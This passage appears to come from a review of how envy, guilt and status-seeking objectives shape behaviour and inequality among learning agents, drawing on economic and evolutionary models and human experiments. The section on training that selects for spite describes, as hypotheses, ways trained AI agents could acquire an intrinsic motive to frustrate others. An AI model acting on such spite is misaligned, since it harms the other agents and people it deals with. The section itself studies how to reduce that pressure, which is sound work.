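| Inequity-averse | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | Concave |
| Mild status seeker | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Concave |
| Own payoff plus difference score | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | Linear |
| Strong status seeker | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 2 | Convex |

Whether agents imitate one another therefore depends on the sign of α + β, not on the sign of β alone, which distinguishes leaders who help from those who harm. The mild status seeker in the table has the same kind of curvature as the inequity-averse agent.

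The kinks in the Fehr–Schmidt penalties can make agents match each other exactly. Suppose that two agents apply these penalties to their actions, as in Clark and Oswald's model, and that each has a private return of 5*a* − *a*²/2, which is highest at *a* = 5. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, an agent that is behind gains by raising its action as far as 6, and one that is ahead gains by lowering its action as far as 4.5. If the other agent chooses anything between those levels, the best response is to match it. The two agents can therefore settle at any common level from 4.5 to 6. They can also settle at a common level if their private optima differ by up to α + β, or 1.5.

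Two strong status seekers with α = 0.5 and β = −1 never want to match each other. Each prefers 6 if the other is below 5.75 and 5.5 if the other is above it. In the only pure-strategy equilibria, one agent chooses 6 and the other chooses 5.5, even though the agents are identical.

Outside the matching range, an inequity-averse agent stops responding. If the other agent moves from 8 to 20, the inequity-averse agent stays at 6, because each unit of catching up still reduces its envy by the same amount. Hopkins (2021), in *Cardinal Sins?*, finds the same result in a large population whose members compare their visible spending. With linear Fehr–Schmidt penalties, an agent's spending depends on its income and rank, but not on how much the others spend. This is because the incentives created by the penalties depend on how many agents are ahead and how many are behind, even though the penalties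 themselves depend on the size of the gaps.

### Comparing payoffs instead of actions

Clark and Oswald's agents compare actions, but the comparison excludes the cost of those actions. In the original Fehr–Schmidt model, agents compare payoffs after costs. As long as β is below 1 and α is not negative, an agent's utility always rises with its own payoff, so if it faces no risk and cannot affect anyone else's payoff, it makes the same choice as a selfish agent. In the last example, every agent would choose 5. This kind of envy leads to overwork only if the comparison leaves something out, for instance if it includes the apples an agent picks but not the energy it uses to pick them.

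When agents do affect each other's payoffs, catching up only sometimes means copying. In the public goods game, contributors catch up with a free rider by giving less, as the free rider does. But if two agents compete for the same resource, copying the more successful one can leave both worse off.

*Self-induced class stratification in competitive societies of agents* (Gros, 2020) simulates a case of this second kind. A hundred agents choose among a hundred options of varying quality, and each agent loses 0.3 for every other agent that picks the same option. All have the same payoff function and differ only in their random starting strategies. If they give relative success no weight, they spread out over the options and earn a wide range of rewards. Once that weight exceeds about 0.75, the population splits into two classes. At a weight of 0.8, 20 upper-class agents each stick to one option,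 and the other 80 all randomise over the options with the same probabilities.

Everyone within a class receives the same reward. By Gros's formulas, the lower class gets about 69% of the average reward at these settings and the upper class about 2.25 times as much as the average, including the satisfaction or distress from comparison. When Gros started all the agents with the same strategy, plus 1% noise, they did not stay uniform. At weights above roughly 2.2, the upper class usually shrinks to a single agent. No agent's material income is higher than it would be without comparison.

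The envy term to which Gros attributes the split also rewards agents for being above average. The term is the logarithm of the agent's reward relative to the mean, multiplied by the agent's probability of choosing the option in question. Successful agents therefore gain by repeating what they already do, while unsuccessful ones gain by spreading their choices. The simulation is good evidence that a self-reinforcing reward for success can divide identical agents into classes that differ in both payoffs and behaviour, but not that inequity aversion can, because a Fehr–Schmidt agent with a positive β loses utility by being ahead.

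### Status as a reason to gamble

Comparison can change an agent's attitude to risk even when the agent cannot affect the others' payoffs. Suppose everyone has 10 and one agent can toss a fair coin to win or lose 2. The inequity-averse agent in the table refuses, because its utility would be 11 after winning and 6 after losing, an average of 8.5. An agent that maximises its own payoff plus its difference score is indifferent, and the strong status seeker accepts because its average utility rises from 10 to 10.5. An agent with a concave Fehr–Schmidt function refuses every such gamble, whatever the others have, so this kind of comparison gives it no reason to create new inequality by taking risks.

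Agents that care about rank behave differently. Suppose everyone consumes 100 and one agent can take a fair bet with a 99% chance of winning 0.01 and a 1% chance of losing 0.99. The amounts are trivial, but a win would move the agent from a tie with everyone to first place.

*Status, Intertemporal Choice, and Risk-Taking* (Ray and Robson, 2012) builds a theory of growth around this incentive. In each generation, every family in a large population can gamble any part of its wealth, then consumes some of what it has and invests the rest for its children. Its utility depends on how much it consumes and on its rank in consumption. Investment has diminishing returns, so poorer families earn more on an extra unit than richer ones and gradually catch up. If nobody gambled, all families would eventually consume the same amount, and any of them would then want to take the tiny bet.

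Ray and Robson prove that the population always converges to the same steady state, in which every family begins each generation with equal wealth and invests an equal amount. The families gamble with the rest, so their consumption is unequal. The spread of consumption is just wide enough that families have no reason to gamble further, because utility, including the effect of rank, rises linearly with consumption across the whole range.

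Suppose utility is 2√*c* + *r*, where *c* is consumption and *r* is the share of families consuming less, with ties counting as half. If each family has 2.83 to consume, gambling spreads consumption between 1 and 4, with an equality score of 0.85. Each family's expected utility is then 3.83, compared with 3.87 if they had all consumed 2.83, because gambling makes consumption riskier and cannot raise the average rank.

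This population is unequal in every generation but not stratified by payoffs, since the children of losers start out equal to the children of winners. Ray and Robson also consider a version where only status matters and production has increasing returns. Wealth then does not converge, so there is an equilibrium without gambling. Similarly, if an early lead makes later gains easier for artificial agents, their ranking can last without any of them taking risks to recreate it.

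Becker, Murphy and Werning found a related incentive to gamble in 2005, in a model with a single contest. *Inequality and risk-taking behaviour* (Hopkins, 2018) sets out and extends their model. Each agent splits its wealth *z* between ordinary consumption *c* and performance in a tournament that rewards agents in order of performance. Richer agents perform better and get larger rewards. Utility is concave in both consumption and rewards, so these agents are averse to risk in the ordinary sense. They may still gamble before the tournament because a little more wealth can lift them past many competitors.

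Let *S*(*z*) be the reward that an agent with wealth *z* wins in equilibrium. If utility is the logarithm of consumption plus the logarithm of the reward, Hopkins's formula implies that an agent will accept a small fair gamble when

$$S'(z) > \frac{S(z)}{c}$$

The left-hand side is the extra reward from one more unit of wealth. It equals the density of competitors at that level of wealth divided by the density of rewards at that rank. It increases when rewards are spread further apart or competitors are bunched closer together, which is why more equal wealth leads to more gambling. Hopkins shows that if rewards are sufficiently equal, wealth can be arbitrarily equal without causing gambling.

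This helps explain a finding that contradicts the earlier models. Those models predict more risk-taking in more equal societies, but Hopkins cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries that found the opposite. Large differences in rewards could cause both the risk-taking and the inequality of wealth. If agents trained by rank take pointless risks, the spacing between rewards is one of the easiest things to change, because the researcher sets it.

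### Caring about gaps or about rank

The same distinction between gaps and ranks matters when agents spend to gain status. In models where people care about their rank in visible spending, each person needs to spend just enough to stay ahead of those below. Economists therefore solve these models starting with the poorest person. If the richest become richer and spend more, nobody below them behaves differently.

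In Hopkins's 2021 model, people care about the size of the gaps and respond to those above them. Utility can also be nonlinear in status, unlike in the Fehr–Schmidt model. If people dislike being behind and enjoy being ahead, each person spends more when anyone richer or poorer does. Under inequity aversion, people below rank α/(α + β) spend more when the rich do but less when the poor do. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, that rank is two thirds of the way up.

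Inequity aversion narrows the range of spending in this model. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 10 to 20, and everyone would spend half their income on visible goods if they had no status concerns. With linear penalties, α = 0.8, β = 0.4 and a standard private utility function, the poorest person raises their spending from 5 to 5.4 to reduce envy, and the richest lowers theirs from 10 to 9.8 to reduce guilt. The range shrinks from 5 to 4.4. If β were −0.8, everyone would spend 0.4 more and the range would stay at 5.

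Stronger aversion can make part of the population behave identically. In one of Hopkins's numerical examples, which uses a different utility function, incomes run from 1 to 2. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, everyone with an income of 1.6 or more spends the same amount, 0.792, while people with lower incomes spend different amounts. With β = 0.2, nobody needs to spend the same as anyone else. Hopkins argues that only people with similar incomes can match each other's spending in this way, because the rich and poor would spend the same only if aversion were implausibly strong.

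Concern about rank and concern about gaps also have different effects when only some people have them. A person who cares about rank should have more reason to spend when few others care, because ordinary spenders are easy to overtake. When people care about gaps and enjoy being ahead, Hopkins finds that their spending rises as more of the population shares the concern. Mixing objectives can therefore intensify competition in the case of rank and dampen it in the case of gaps.

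### Comparison networks

In the models so far, agents compare themselves with everyone. If they compare themselves only with their neighbours in a network, otherwise identical agents can end up in different classes because they occupy different positions in the network.

In an example with six agents, each has the same private return as before, 5*a* − *a*²/2, and loses one unit of utility for every unit by which each neighbour's action exceeds its own. Four of the agents are all linked to one another. The other two are linked to each other, and one of them is also linked to one of the four. An agent with three neighbours at a common level will match them up to a level of 8, since each neighbour adds one to its incentive to keep up, while an agent with a single neighbour will match it only up to 6. In one equilibrium, the four choose 8 and the pair choose 6, despite the link between the two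 groups.

The higher class in this example is higher only in its actions. Its members each have a utility of 8, while all six agents would have 12.5 if they stayed at 5, which is also an equilibrium. Immorlica, Kranton and colleagues (2017) prove a much more general result in *Social Status in Networks*. In their status game, cohesion, a measure of how closely connected a set of players is, determines the action of each class. In the equilibrium with the highest actions, which is also the most inefficient, the largest of the most cohesive sets forms the top class. Players who belong to no set more cohesive than the whole network form the bottom class.

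The six-agent example depends on each agent adding up its comparisons with its neighbours. If each agent averaged them instead, as in the Fehr–Schmidt formula, three neighbours would create no more pressure than one. The group of four could then sustain a level of at most 6, the same as the pair. A researcher who connects learning agents in a network can therefore introduce or remove this source of classes just by choosing whether to sum or average the comparisons.

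Agents may also be able to choose their neighbours. Golub and Sadler (2021), in *Games on Endogenous Networks*, study networks in which nobody wants to drop a link and no two players both want to add one. In their status game, a person with more friends has more reason to spend on visible goods, but big spenders make less attractive friends because others look worse next to them. If a high spender and a low spender are friends, anyone who spends an amount in between is friends with both. The network therefore consists of cliques, possibly overlapping, whose members spend similar amounts. Stronger status concerns break it into smaller cliques.

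Such cliques don't prove status-seeking, because Golub and Sadler get the same structure when students benefit from hard-working friends but have less time for friendship the harder they work. Classes can also form without differences in ability. *Endogenous Identity in a Social Network* (2024) gives a condition, again based on cohesion, under which equally able people choose different social identities and so form classes that behave differently.

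### Sorting by skill

An agent that dislikes inequality can sometimes escape it by moving. Cabrales and Calvó-Armengol (2007), in *Interdependent preferences and segregating equilibria*, analyse a labour market with two types of worker, one more productive. Firms choose locations on a ring and compete for workers. Each worker compares their pay with that of workers at the same location and the two nearest locations. In equilibrium, every worker earns their full productivity, each firm hires only one type, and empty locations separate the two types.

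Suppose the productivities are 10 and 6, and the less productive worker has an α of only 0.01. Envy of a coworker who earns 10 lowers this worker's utility by 0.04, from 6 to 5.96. A new firm at an empty location can attract the worker by offering 5.98 and keep 0.02 as profit. Mixed firms therefore lose their less productive workers if there is any aversion at all, however weak. If the workers were purely selfish, any arrangement of workers among firms would be possible.

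This result can reverse when people seek status. Cabrales and Calvó-Armengol describe an earlier theory by Robert Frank, in which people like to earn more than their colleagues and dislike earning less. Highly productive workers then accept pay below the value of what they produce in exchange for being at the top, and the firm uses the difference to compensate those below them.

This works under the same condition as the one for curvature. If two workers share what they jointly produce, a pay gap of *g* between them lowers the sum of their utilities by (α + β)*g*. Under inequity aversion, α + β is positive, so no unequal division can make both workers at least as well off as they would be apart. The more productive worker would leave if pay were equal, so unequal workers separate. When status-seeking is strong enough that β is below −α, both can gain by staying together. For example, if they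 would earn 10 and 6 apart, and α = 0.5 and β = −1, they could share their total of 16 as 8.8 and 7.2. This narrows the pay gap from 4 to 1.6 and raises their utilities from 10 and 6 to 10.4 and 6.4.

### Narrower gaps within groups, wider gaps between them?

These models suggest that comparison narrows differences within groups and widens them between groups. The narrowing within groups holds for actions when comparison is concave, but the widening between groups needs more assumptions.

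Suppose four agents would choose levels of 10, 8, 4 and 2 if they ignored one another. They have the concave preferences from the first numerical example, and the calculation leaves out the rise in effort that status-seeking adds equally to all of them. The table shows their choices when each agent compares itself only with its partner in a fixed pair, and when each compares itself with all the others.

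| Comparison | Upper pair | Lower pair | Gap within each pair | Gap between the pairs' averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 8 | 4, 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Within each pair | 9.5, 8.5 | 3.5, 2.5 | 1 | 6 |
| Among all four | 8.4, 7.2 | 4.8, 3.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

Comparison within the pairs halves the gap inside each pair but leaves the gap between the pairs at 6. If everyone compared with everyone, the gap between the pairs would fall to 3.6. Separate comparison groups widen the gap only relative to that case, because they preserve a difference that already existed.

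Sorting appears to support the claim more strongly, but mostly because workers move between firms. If two firms each employ one worker who earns 10 and one who earns 6, both pay 8 on average. After the workers sort themselves, one firm pays both its workers 10 and the other pays both 6, so the inequality is now between the firms instead of within them. Each worker's pay is unchanged, so the equality score for the whole population is too.

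Sorting also requires that agents can move to another group and have a reason to do so. Cabrales and Calvó-Armengol give an example of a ring with four locations, where a mixed arrangement survives because each worker sees too much of the ring to avoid the other type. They also expect no sorting if a single employer has enough market power to pay everyone the same. Moving costs reduce sorting too. In most multi-agent training, agents cannot leave their group.

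Incomes can actually grow further apart when the choice of comparison group affects what people go on to earn. Stark and Yitzhaki, in *Labour Migration as a Response to Relative Deprivation*, treat migration as a way to leave a group in which too many others have higher incomes. Stark (2011), in *Endogenous Selection of Comparison Groups, Human Capital Formation, and Tax Policy*, considers a less welcome change of group, in which a person who acquires more skill starts to compare themselves with better-paid people. Suppose someone with α = 1 earns 6 among colleagues who also earn 6, and could train for a job that pays 8 among colleagues who earn 11. Training would raise their income but lower their utility from 6 to 5, so they turn it down, and the gap between the two groups stays wider than it would be if nobody made comparisons.

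## Models of selection: what survives when success is relative

The agents in the last section's models cared how they compared with others. Selection can make agents behave as if they cared even when none of them does. If a training run copies the top-scoring half of its agents and deletes the rest, an agent survives by outscoring others, whatever its own objective is. Selection on relative payoff can by itself produce behaviour that harms everyone.

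### Harming rivals in a small population

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a rare mutant cannot spread once everyone else uses it. The original definition assumes an infinite population, in which one mutant has no effect on what the others earn on average. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the concept to finite populations, where a mutant can lower its own payoff and still spread if it lowers the others' payoffs by more.

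Suppose three agents earn 10 each, and one of them gives up 1 to lower each of the others' payoffs by 2. The payoffs become 9, 8 and 8. If agents leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, the harmful agent's expected share of the next generation rises from 33% to 36%. A strategy is stable against such mutants only if no single agent can get ahead of the rest by abandoning it. The same condition defines a symmetric equilibrium among agents that maximise the difference objective, so selection in a small population favours the same behaviour as that objective, even if no agent has that objective.

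Schaffer applied the idea to business in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989). A firm that sacrifices profit to hurt its competitors lowers its own chance of survival, but it can still be more likely to survive than they are.

If an agent can harm only one rival at a time, the effect weakens quickly as the population grows, because the harm lowers the others' average payoff by only 1/(*N* − 1) of its size. In a population of 100, the rival must lose more than 99 times what the agent gives up for the agent to gain relative to that average.

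Refusing to help works in the same way. Suppose helping a randomly chosen partner earns the helper 1 and the partner *b*. In a population of ten, an agent that refuses still comes out ahead of the helpers if *b* is above 9, because a helper cannot meet itself and so meets helpers slightly less often than the refuser does. Making cooperation more valuable can therefore favour spite. *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* (Heydon, 2023) discusses this problem, which Forber and Smead raised in 2014, and finds that synergistic costs and benefits may partly solve it.

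### Three firms in one market

In a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce, relative success can be costly. Suppose there are three firms, and the price minus unit cost is 12 − *Q*, where *Q* is their total output. A firm that produces *q* earns *q*(12 − *Q*).

If the other two firms produce 3 each, a selfish firm that produces *q* earns *q*(6 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 3. In equilibrium, all three therefore produce 3 and earn 9. They could earn 12 each by producing 2, but then any one of them could gain by producing more.

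Under the difference objective, firm *i* maximises

$$(q_i - \bar q)(12 - Q)$$

where $\bar q$ is the average output of the other two. As long as the price is above cost, a firm gets ahead by selling more units than its rivals. Output rises until the margin is gone, with each firm producing 4 and earning nothing. Economists call this the Walrasian outcome, and it is the one that firms would reach if they all ignored their own effect on the price.

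No other equilibrium exists in pure strategies. If its rivals produce *s* between them, a firm that produces 4 has a difference score of (8 − *s*)²/2, which is never negative, so every firm can guarantee itself at least zero. Since the three scores add up to zero, each must be zero in equilibrium. A firm could then do better by switching to 4 unless its rivals produce 8 in total. Every pair of firms must therefore produce 8 in total, which is possible only if each firm produces 4.

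The same market gives different results for other objectives:

| Objective of all three firms | Output of each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| Total profit of the group | 2 | 12 |
| Inequity aversion (α = 1, β = 0.5) | Any common level from 2.4 to 3.43 | 11.5 down to 5.9 |
| Own profit only | 3 | 9 |
| Own profit plus difference score | 3.43 | 5.9 |
| Difference objective | 4 | 0 |

Inequity-averse firms can do better or worse than selfish ones, depending on the output level they settle at. Guilt discourages a firm from producing more than the others, which makes low output sustainable, but envy discourages it from cutting back alone when output is high. The population is uniform in payoffs and behaviour in every row, so uniformity does not indicate whether the population is prosperous.

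The damage also depends on the number of firms. With eleven, selfish firms would each produce 1 and earn 1, while firms with the difference objective would each produce about 1.09 and earn nothing. The difference objective destroys little profit in this case because competition among selfish firms would already have removed most of it.

### Copying the most successful

Firms can reach the Walrasian outcome without calculating anything. *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) builds on a 1997 result by the economist Vega-Redondo. In that model, every firm copies whichever output earned the most in the previous period and occasionally makes a mistake. If mistakes are very rare, the firms spend almost all their time at the Walrasian output.

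In the three-firm market, suppose all firms produce 3 and one accidentally produces 4. Its profit falls from 9 to 8, but its rivals' profits fall to 6, so they copy it. If all firms instead produce 4 and one cuts its output to 2, it earns 4 while its rivals earn 8. Nobody copies the firm that cut back, even though its decision made everyone better off. The firms use their rivals' profits only as information about what works, not because they want to beat each other.

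Schipper (2004), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, found that Vega-Redondo's result also holds for a class of games that includes shared resources and contests for a prize. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* finds that, in contests with costly entry, stability in a finite population implies more entry and effort than Nash equilibrium does, and that contestants can together spend more than the prize is worth.

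However, *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) shows that if firms' costs differ even slightly, every outcome in which they all choose the same output occurs some of the time in the long run. Imitation still makes behaviour uniform, but it no longer determines which behaviour the firms share. In the paper's market experiments with people, the Walrasian outcome was nevertheless a good predictor.

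Ding and colleagues also let firms change the rule by which they choose their output. A firm can imitate, or it can choose the output that would maximise its own profit given what the others just produced. From time to time, it reconsiders its rule by looking at the average profit each firm has earned since adopting its current rule. Apart from mistakes, firms adopt only rules that some firm is already using, and they always have some chance of picking the most successful one.

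All firms end up with the same rule, but that rule need not be imitation. Suppose three imitators have each produced 4 and earned nothing for nine periods, and one switches by mistake to maximising its own profit. It cuts its output to 2 and earns 4, while the other two earn 8 each. But the imitators' average over ten periods is only 0.8, compared with 4 for the new rule, so the new rule looks better and they may adopt it. If they do, each firm moves to an output of 3 and earns 9.

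If mistakes about rules are rarer than mistakes about output, the market ends up in the long run with either profit-maximisers who produce 3 or imitators who produce 4. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, imitators can also settle at a range of other outputs. Contrary to an earlier conjecture, imitators do not necessarily take over, even though they earn more than profit-maximisers when the two compete in the same market. This is because firms compare averages over different stretches of time, and because a firm that has changed its rule but not yet its output earns exactly as much as the others. Selection that compares agents over their whole histories is therefore less favourable to spite than selection that compares them only in the latest round.

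### Cooperation in the stag hunt

In a stag hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and hunting a hare alone. In the version used by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*, the payoffs are as follows, with difference scores in brackets:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 10 (0) | 1 (−7) |
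| **Hunt hare** | 8 (7) | 5 (0) |

Selfish players have no reason to leave a successful stag hunt, since switching to hare would earn them 8 instead of 10. Under the difference objective, hunting hare is better whatever the other player does. It scores 7 instead of 0 if the other hunts stag, and 0 instead of −7 if the other hunts hare. The cooperative equilibrium disappears, and both players earn 5 instead of 10.

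A weaker taste for being ahead can have the same effect. A player whose partner hunts stag will defect if 8 − 7β is above 10, which means β is below about −0.29. Inequity-averse players have a positive β, so mutual stag hunting remains an equilibrium for them. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a player needs to be two thirds sure that its partner will hunt stag, the same as a selfish player, because the effects of envy and guilt cancel out.

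Selection can remove cooperation in the same way if a player's success depends only on how its payoff compares with its current opponent's. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) studies this in Hawk–Dove, a game like Chicken in which hawks fight over a resource and doves share it. If the resource is worth 1 and a fight costs 2, two hawks get −0.5 each on average, two doves get 0.5 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 1 while the dove gets 0. If success depends on average payoff across the population, hawks and doves settle at half each and both earn 0.25.

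If players instead switch to the strategy of any opponent that outscores them, hawks replace all the doves, because a hawk always outscores a dove when they meet. The population, previously stratified by behaviour, becomes uniform and much poorer, with everyone earning −0.5. Comparison with the opponent eliminates the doves once it makes up a third of the measure of success.

Spite requires that an agent can harm a large enough part of the group it is compared with. The population doesn't have to be small, since in this model it is infinite. The comparison group may be a whole population of three or a single opponent out of millions.

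Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, lets populations with different degrees of spite compete. The least spiteful wins in one prisoner's dilemma, and the most spiteful wins in another. Karev calculates growth as an agent's own payoff minus a share of its opponent's, with a larger share for more spiteful agents. This subtraction slows the growth of spiteful agents in the first game, where mutual defection pays 1, but speeds it up in the second, where mutual defection pays −2. Adding 3 to every payoff in the second game would reverse the winner without changing any player's incentives. Karev reports that all degrees of spite persist in a third game, but mutual defection pays 1 there too, so by the model's growth rates the least spiteful should eventually win. The results are weak evidence about which preferences would survive in practice.

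### Can inequity aversion survive?

An inequity-averse agent sometimes gives up payoff, so selection on payoff might eliminate it. Economists study whether it does with the indirect evolutionary approach. Agents choose actions to maximise their own utility, which can include envy and guilt, but they reproduce according to their material payoffs, so selection acts on their objectives.

According to the summary in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), social preferences can survive in two main ways. They can change how opponents behave, as when a reputation for rejecting low offers leads to better offers. They can also survive when agents with similar preferences meet more often than by chance. The first way seems to require that opponents know whom they are facing. In Kim and Lee's 2023 bargaining model, inequity aversion evolved when players knew each other's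 type, but this result did not hold when types were uncertain.

*Egalitarianism and Evolution* (Torsell, 2026) uses a model to show that repeated play can replace this knowledge. Pairs of agents divide 10 units fifty times. Each agent demands 2.5, 5 or 7.5, and both get nothing if the demands total more than 10. One type of agent is selfish, and the other has α = β = 0.25. The agents do not know each other's type. Each starts with random beliefs about its partner, updates them by counting the partner's past demands, and makes the demand with the highest expected utility.

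Each cell shows the average total payoff of the type in the row over the fifty rounds:

| | Selfish partner | Inequity-averse partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 228 | 223 |
| **Inequity-averse** | 236 | 234 |

The inequity-averse type earns more against either partner, so it takes over under any process in which higher-earning types grow faster. Torsell also simulated 1,000 populations of 200 agents with random starting proportions. Inequity aversion took over completely in 990 and selfishness in the other 10, all of which started with very few inequity-averse agents.

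The inequity-averse agents do well partly because they concede less readily. Suppose an agent thinks its partner will demand either 5 or 7.5. A selfish agent gives in and demands 2.5 once it thinks 7.5 is more than 50% likely, but an inequity-averse agent waits until it is more than 71% likely. Mixed pairs therefore settle on an unequal split favouring the inequity-averse agent in 7% of cases and the selfish agent in only 2%. Two inequity-averse agents also agree after about three rounds on average, compared with six for two selfish agents, so they waste less.

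This is good evidence that inequity aversion can spread without visible types, but the advantage depends on the game. When the possible demands are 4, 5 and 6, both types earn almost the same payoff, 222 or 223. Torsell notes that other preferences or other games could change the outcome. The comparison also omits an obvious competitor, an agent with the same envy but no guilt, which would resist a low share just as firmly and be more willing to take a high one.

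*Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2009) provides some evidence that envy alone can sustain costly punishment. In its evolutionary model of a public goods game, aversion to being behind is enough to produce the level of punishment seen in experiments.

Sensitivity to inequality can also rise and fall in cycles. Ahmed and Karlapalem (2014), in *Inequity Aversion and the Evolution of Cooperation*, simulate agents that either always cooperate or always defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent also has a sensitivity λ between 0 and 5, and accepts a partner with probability

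$$e^{-\lambda |r_i - r_j|}$$

where the *r*'s are the payoffs that the two have accumulated so far in that generation. Both must accept before they play. Agents with higher payoffs leave more offspring, which inherit their type and sensitivity with some mutation. Inequality here affects only the choice of partner, so this is not Fehr–Schmidt utility.

Everyone starts a generation with a payoff of zero, so defectors can exploit cooperators at first. The defectors' payoffs then diverge from the cooperators', and sensitive cooperators avoid them and play with each other. Cooperators grow to more than 75% of the population. More tolerant cooperators then gain an advantage, because they turn down fewer games and most of their partners cooperate anyway. Average sensitivity falls until defectors can invade again. In one run, average sensitivity among cooperators fell from 4.2 to 0.3 over 400 generations,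 and the share of cooperators fell from 84% to 8%.

Neither type wins permanently in this well-mixed population, and the cycles are irregular. Cooperation is much steadier when agents can play only with their neighbours on a grid. In both cases, cooperation disappears once its cost reaches half the benefit. Some of the coexistence comes from the design, since each offspring has a 10% chance that its type is reset at random, which constantly puts defectors back into a cooperative population.

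In *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2013), the amount of migration between generations determines whether selfish or other-regarding preferences evolve. A few friendly agents that happen to be near each other can set off a sudden spread of concern for others.

### When learning removes differences

Selection makes a population uniform by replacing some of its members, but learning can do so without replacing any. In the model by Hu and colleagues, agents keep a running average of their regret about each action, meaning how much more that action would have earned than the policy they were using, and choose actions with higher regret more often. Each agent belongs to a large population and plays against members of neighbouring populations.

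If two agents start with different regrets but then receive the same feedback, the difference between their average regrets shrinks to 1/*t* of its original size after *t* rounds. The variance of regrets across the population therefore falls as 1/*t*². Hu and colleagues prove that this variance goes to zero and that all members of a population end up with the same policy. Policies converged as predicted in simulations with 100 agents per population, six games and three network structures.

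The proof assumes a continuum of agents in each population, with identical payoffs and identical feedback. It applies to each population separately, so two neighbouring populations can converge on different policies and stay different. The result also depends on how agents learn, and Hu and colleagues note that differences generally remain under two other common methods, Q-learning and Cross learning.

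Relative-payoff objectives fit these assumptions if all agents have the same α and β and compare their payoff in each game with their current opponent's. The comparison then only changes the numbers in the payoff table, so the theorem still applies. But if agents compare total earnings, one that is ahead and one that is behind can get different rewards for the same action. Their feedback is then no longer identical, so the theorem does not rule out lasting subgroups. The same is true if α or β varies between agents.

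### When training selects for spite

An agent that harms others because harm was useful during selection may or may not come to want it. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a report from 2023, define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. They describe four ways in which training could produce it:

- Spite can serve as a commitment. If others believe that an agent will accept large losses in a conflict, they may give in to its demands.
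- It can be a direct route to a high score, for instance when only the agent with the highest score survives.
- An agent can learn it from human examples, such as those of people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it.
- It can result from faulty generalisation, as when an agent that has learned to punish defectors goes on to punish far too harshly.

These are arguments about what could happen, not observations of trained systems. Even observing behaviour may not show whether an agent has a relative-payoff objective. A firm that produces 4 in the three-firm market could want to beat its rivals or just be imitating the most successful one.

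To reduce the pressure towards spite, Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on absolute instead of relative performance and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. They also suggest removing games like Chicken, which reward a reputation for aggression. They acknowledge the risk that other agents may offer worse deals to an agent they see as less spiteful.

Sometimes a ranking is hard to avoid, as in a tournament between submitted strategies. In *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (Cooperative AI Foundation), Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups. Each strategy plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so harming an opponent cannot improve its rank. In the Cournot example, this would mean ranking each firm only against firms in other markets. If its rivals produce 3 each, its best output would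 then be 3, as for a selfish firm, instead of the 4.5 that maximises its lead over them. But each strategy meets only about half as many opponents, which makes the ranking less reliable.

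## Experiments with people

Experiments with people show which values of α and β occur in practice, and whether groups with such preferences converge or split. These experiments are only indirect evidence about trained agents, because a researcher writes an agent's α and β into its reward but has to infer a person's from their choices.

### Estimates of α and β

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combines 289 estimates from 40 articles, giving more weight to precise ones and accounting for studies that supplied many estimates. The average is 0.47 for α (95% interval 0.30 to 0.64) and 0.33 for β (95% interval 0.27 to 0.40).

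The average participant dislikes both being behind and being ahead, but the individual estimates vary a lot. Of the 145 estimates of α, 57 are zero or negative, meaning those participants did not mind others being ahead of them, or even liked it. Of the 144 estimates of β, 21 are zero or negative. In the studies that estimated both, α was larger than β only about 40% of the time, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

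Estimates of α and β depend heavily on the type of experiment. In games where the other player also makes decisions, such as the ultimatum game, the averages are about 0.83 for α and 0.23 for β. When one person chooses how to divide money and the other has no say, they are 0.24 for α and 0.37 for β. Someone who rejects a low offer may be annoyed with the person who made it, as well as unhappy about the gap. Nunnari and Pozzi therefore think that an α measured in a game also includes reciprocity, the wish to return kind or unkind treatment.

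This makes it risky to copy average human values into artificial agents. Two agents with α = 0.47 and β = 0.33 would both stand firm in the game of Chicken described earlier and earn nothing, because their β is just below the 1/3 needed to make yielding worthwhile. Nunnari and Pozzi also calculate averages that correct for journals favoring certain results, although they find no compelling evidence of such a bias. Two agents with the corrected values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.40, could both yield and earn 3 each. Each would yield if it thought the other was at least 9% likely to do so.

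### The same people in different games

If α and β describe a person, values measured in one game should predict what that person does in another. *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2010) tested this with 72 students, 61 of whom made choices consistent enough to analyse. Each student played each of four games once and learned no results until the end.

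The experimenters measured each student's α by the lowest offer the student would accept in an ultimatum game. To measure β, they asked each student to choose 21 times between keeping £20 while the other person got nothing and both getting £*x*, with *x* running from 0 to 20. A student who is indifferent at £*x* has β = 1 − *x*/20, so one who is indifferent at £11 has a β of 0.45.

Blanco and colleagues then used these values to predict other decisions. In a two-player public goods game, each pound in the pot paid each player £0.70, so anyone with β below 0.3 should have given nothing. The threshold was also 0.3 in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, because a second mover who defected on a cooperator gained £3 but ended up £10 ahead.

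| Decision | Who should make it | Number who should | Number who did | Of those who should | Of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give nothing to the public good | β < 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
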